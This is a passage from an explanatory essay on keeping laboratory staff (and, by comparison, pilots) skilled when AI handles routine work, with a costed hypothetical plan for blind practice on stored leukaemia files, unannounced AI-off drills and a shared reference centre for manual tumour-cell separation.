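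When a laboratory uses two methods for the same test, it must compare their results at least twice a year. Many laboratories also run an old and a new method side by side before they switch. No rule requires them to keep running the old method after the switch. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, also requires laboratories to assess staff competence and compare their results with those of other laboratories.

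All these duties apply to the methods a laboratory uses for patients. If it gives up manual separation, its staff can pass every assessment without being able to separate tumour cells manually. Outside test samples don't reveal the gap either, because staff analyse them with the usual machine and its software. A laboratory can use the rules to preserve the skill by keeping the manual method as an approved backup for patients' samples. It would then have to assess the people who use it and compare the two methods regularly.

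### A plan for one laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory uses AI to label cells in 1,500 leukaemia samples a year, which six technologists review. It also runs 60 blood samples a year through a machine that captures tumour cells. If each leukaemia sample takes 10.5 minutes by hand and 4.2 with AI, as at the Mayo Clinic, the AI saves about 158 hours a year.

The laboratory should keep all six technologists practised in gating samples by hand, because all six check the AI's labels. Taking over from the AI would require fewer skilled people. If it broke down, the laboratory would have to gate about 29 samples a week by hand, which would take five hours instead of two, and two or three competent people could easily do that.

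**How many cases should each technologist handle?** Each technologist gates four samples a month without seeing the AI's labels. Two come from current patients and two are stored files with known answers. The 48 samples a year take each person 8.4 hours. For all six technologists, that is about 50 hours, roughly a third of the time the AI saves. Everyone can practise on the same stored files, so the laboratory doesn't have to divide too few cases among too many people.

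Practice on patients' samples alone would give technologists too little experience of the most important skill, catching leukaemia that the AI has missed. At the Mayo network's rate of 13 missed positive cases in 874, a technologist who gated 24 randomly chosen samples a year would meet a missed case about once every three years. The laboratory therefore makes sure that half of the 24 stored files it uses each year contain leukaemia that is easy to overlook, such as cells without CD5 or samples with barely enough cells to count as positive. The other half contain no leukaemia, so that nobody can get full marks by calling everything suspicious.

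**How should the laboratory score the results blind?** A staff member who does no gating removes the AI's labels and the patients' names, gives each file a new number, and mixes the stored files with the current ones. The technologists record their answers before they see anyone else's. For the stored files, two specialists from another laboratory have already agreed on the right answers, because the laboratory's own senior staff may overlook the same cells as their colleagues. The software prevents anyone from sending out stored files as patients' reports. For current samples, the laboratory sends a report only after comparing the technologist's answer with the AI's and settling any disagreement, so each patient gets two readings.

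A year's results can be misleading because they cover only 12 difficult positive files. Suppose the pass mark is nine. A technologist who recognises 90 per cent of such files will pass 97 per cent of the time, but one who recognises only 60 per cent will still pass 23 per cent of the time. With 24 difficult files and a pass mark of 19, the stronger technologist would still pass 97 per cent of the time, but the weaker one would pass only 4 per cent of the time. The laboratory can reach 24 by combining two years' results or by adding one difficult file a month, which takes each person about two more hours a year.

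Technologists who fail should practise with a colleague and try again. Until they pass, someone else should double-check the cases they review. If managers also used the scores to decide pay, staff would have a reason to avoid practice, as pilots do when they fear flight data alerts.

Four times a year, the laboratory also switches the AI off for a morning without warning. With about six samples a day, this adds less than 40 minutes of work. Staff can run the AI afterwards, before they send the reports, so no patient goes without it. The exercise shows whether the manual procedure still works, including passwords, templates and written instructions that nobody has used for months.

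**When should an organisation rely on a shared reference centre?** Separating tumour cells from blood by hand takes much longer to practise than gating. If one practice run takes four hours, two people who each practise once a month will need 96 hours a year, almost twice the total for the gating programme. They would use healthy donors' blood with a known number of cancer cells added, so that no patient's cells are lost.

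For this skill, the laboratory could join nine similar ones in paying for a shared centre. If each laboratory has six samples a year that need manual work, none can give even one person 12 cases, but a centre that receives all 60 can keep five people in practice. This suits samples that survive the journey and can wait.

The centre must also be able to cope when several laboratories need it at once. Suppose it can process ten extra samples a week, and a faulty batch of antibodies stops the machines at all ten laboratories. If each laboratory normally runs one or two samples a week, the centre would receive 10 to 20 a week, up to twice its spare capacity. The laboratories should therefore agree in advance which patients come first. They should also test the arrangement twice a year by sending part of a sample to the centre while the machine processes the rest.

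The centre could also prepare the samples of known content that each laboratory needs to check its own capture machine.

All these numbers are starting points. No evidence shows that four samples a month are enough, so the laboratory should increase the number if scores fall and could reduce it if they stay high.

### How do the measures compare?

| Measure | Evidence that it preserves skill | Cost | Risk to patients or passengers |
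|---|---|---|---|
| Manual practice on real work | Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately, but no randomised trial | Low for pilots, higher where manual work is slow | Occasional accidents, or missed disease |
| Flight simulators | Long used, but familiar exercises may not test real skill | High | None during practice |
| Stored images and files | Little direct evidence, but very close to the real task | Low | None, if kept apart from patients' reports |
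| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | One small experiment found less deference; no long-term test | Extra time on each case | Low, because the AI still checks the case |
| Unannounced breaks from AI | No trial | Low | Patients may lose the AI's help during the break |
| Deliberately false advice | No trial | Moderate, plus stress for staff | Serious on live cases, none on old ones |
| Teaching basic skills before AI | Plausible, but no long-term trial | Slower training | Trainees may miss more while working without AI |
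| Shared reference centre | Follows from the arithmetic of practice; untested here | Fees, transport and delay | Samples may spoil, or the centre may be overwhelmed |

For work that consists of judging images or data, practice on stored cases is the best place to start. It is cheap and safe, and it measures skill as well as maintaining it, so an organisation soon finds out whether staff are getting worse. Asking staff to decide before they see the AI's answer is also worthwhile where there is time.

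Airlines have less choice about how pilots practise, because simulators are the only safe place to practise a stall or a failed engine. But Advani argues that simulators are too forgiving and cannot give pilots the confidence that comes from real flights. Pilots can get that experience, at a small risk, by flying manually for short periods in good weather and light traffic. Long-haul pilots need this practice most because they make so few landings.
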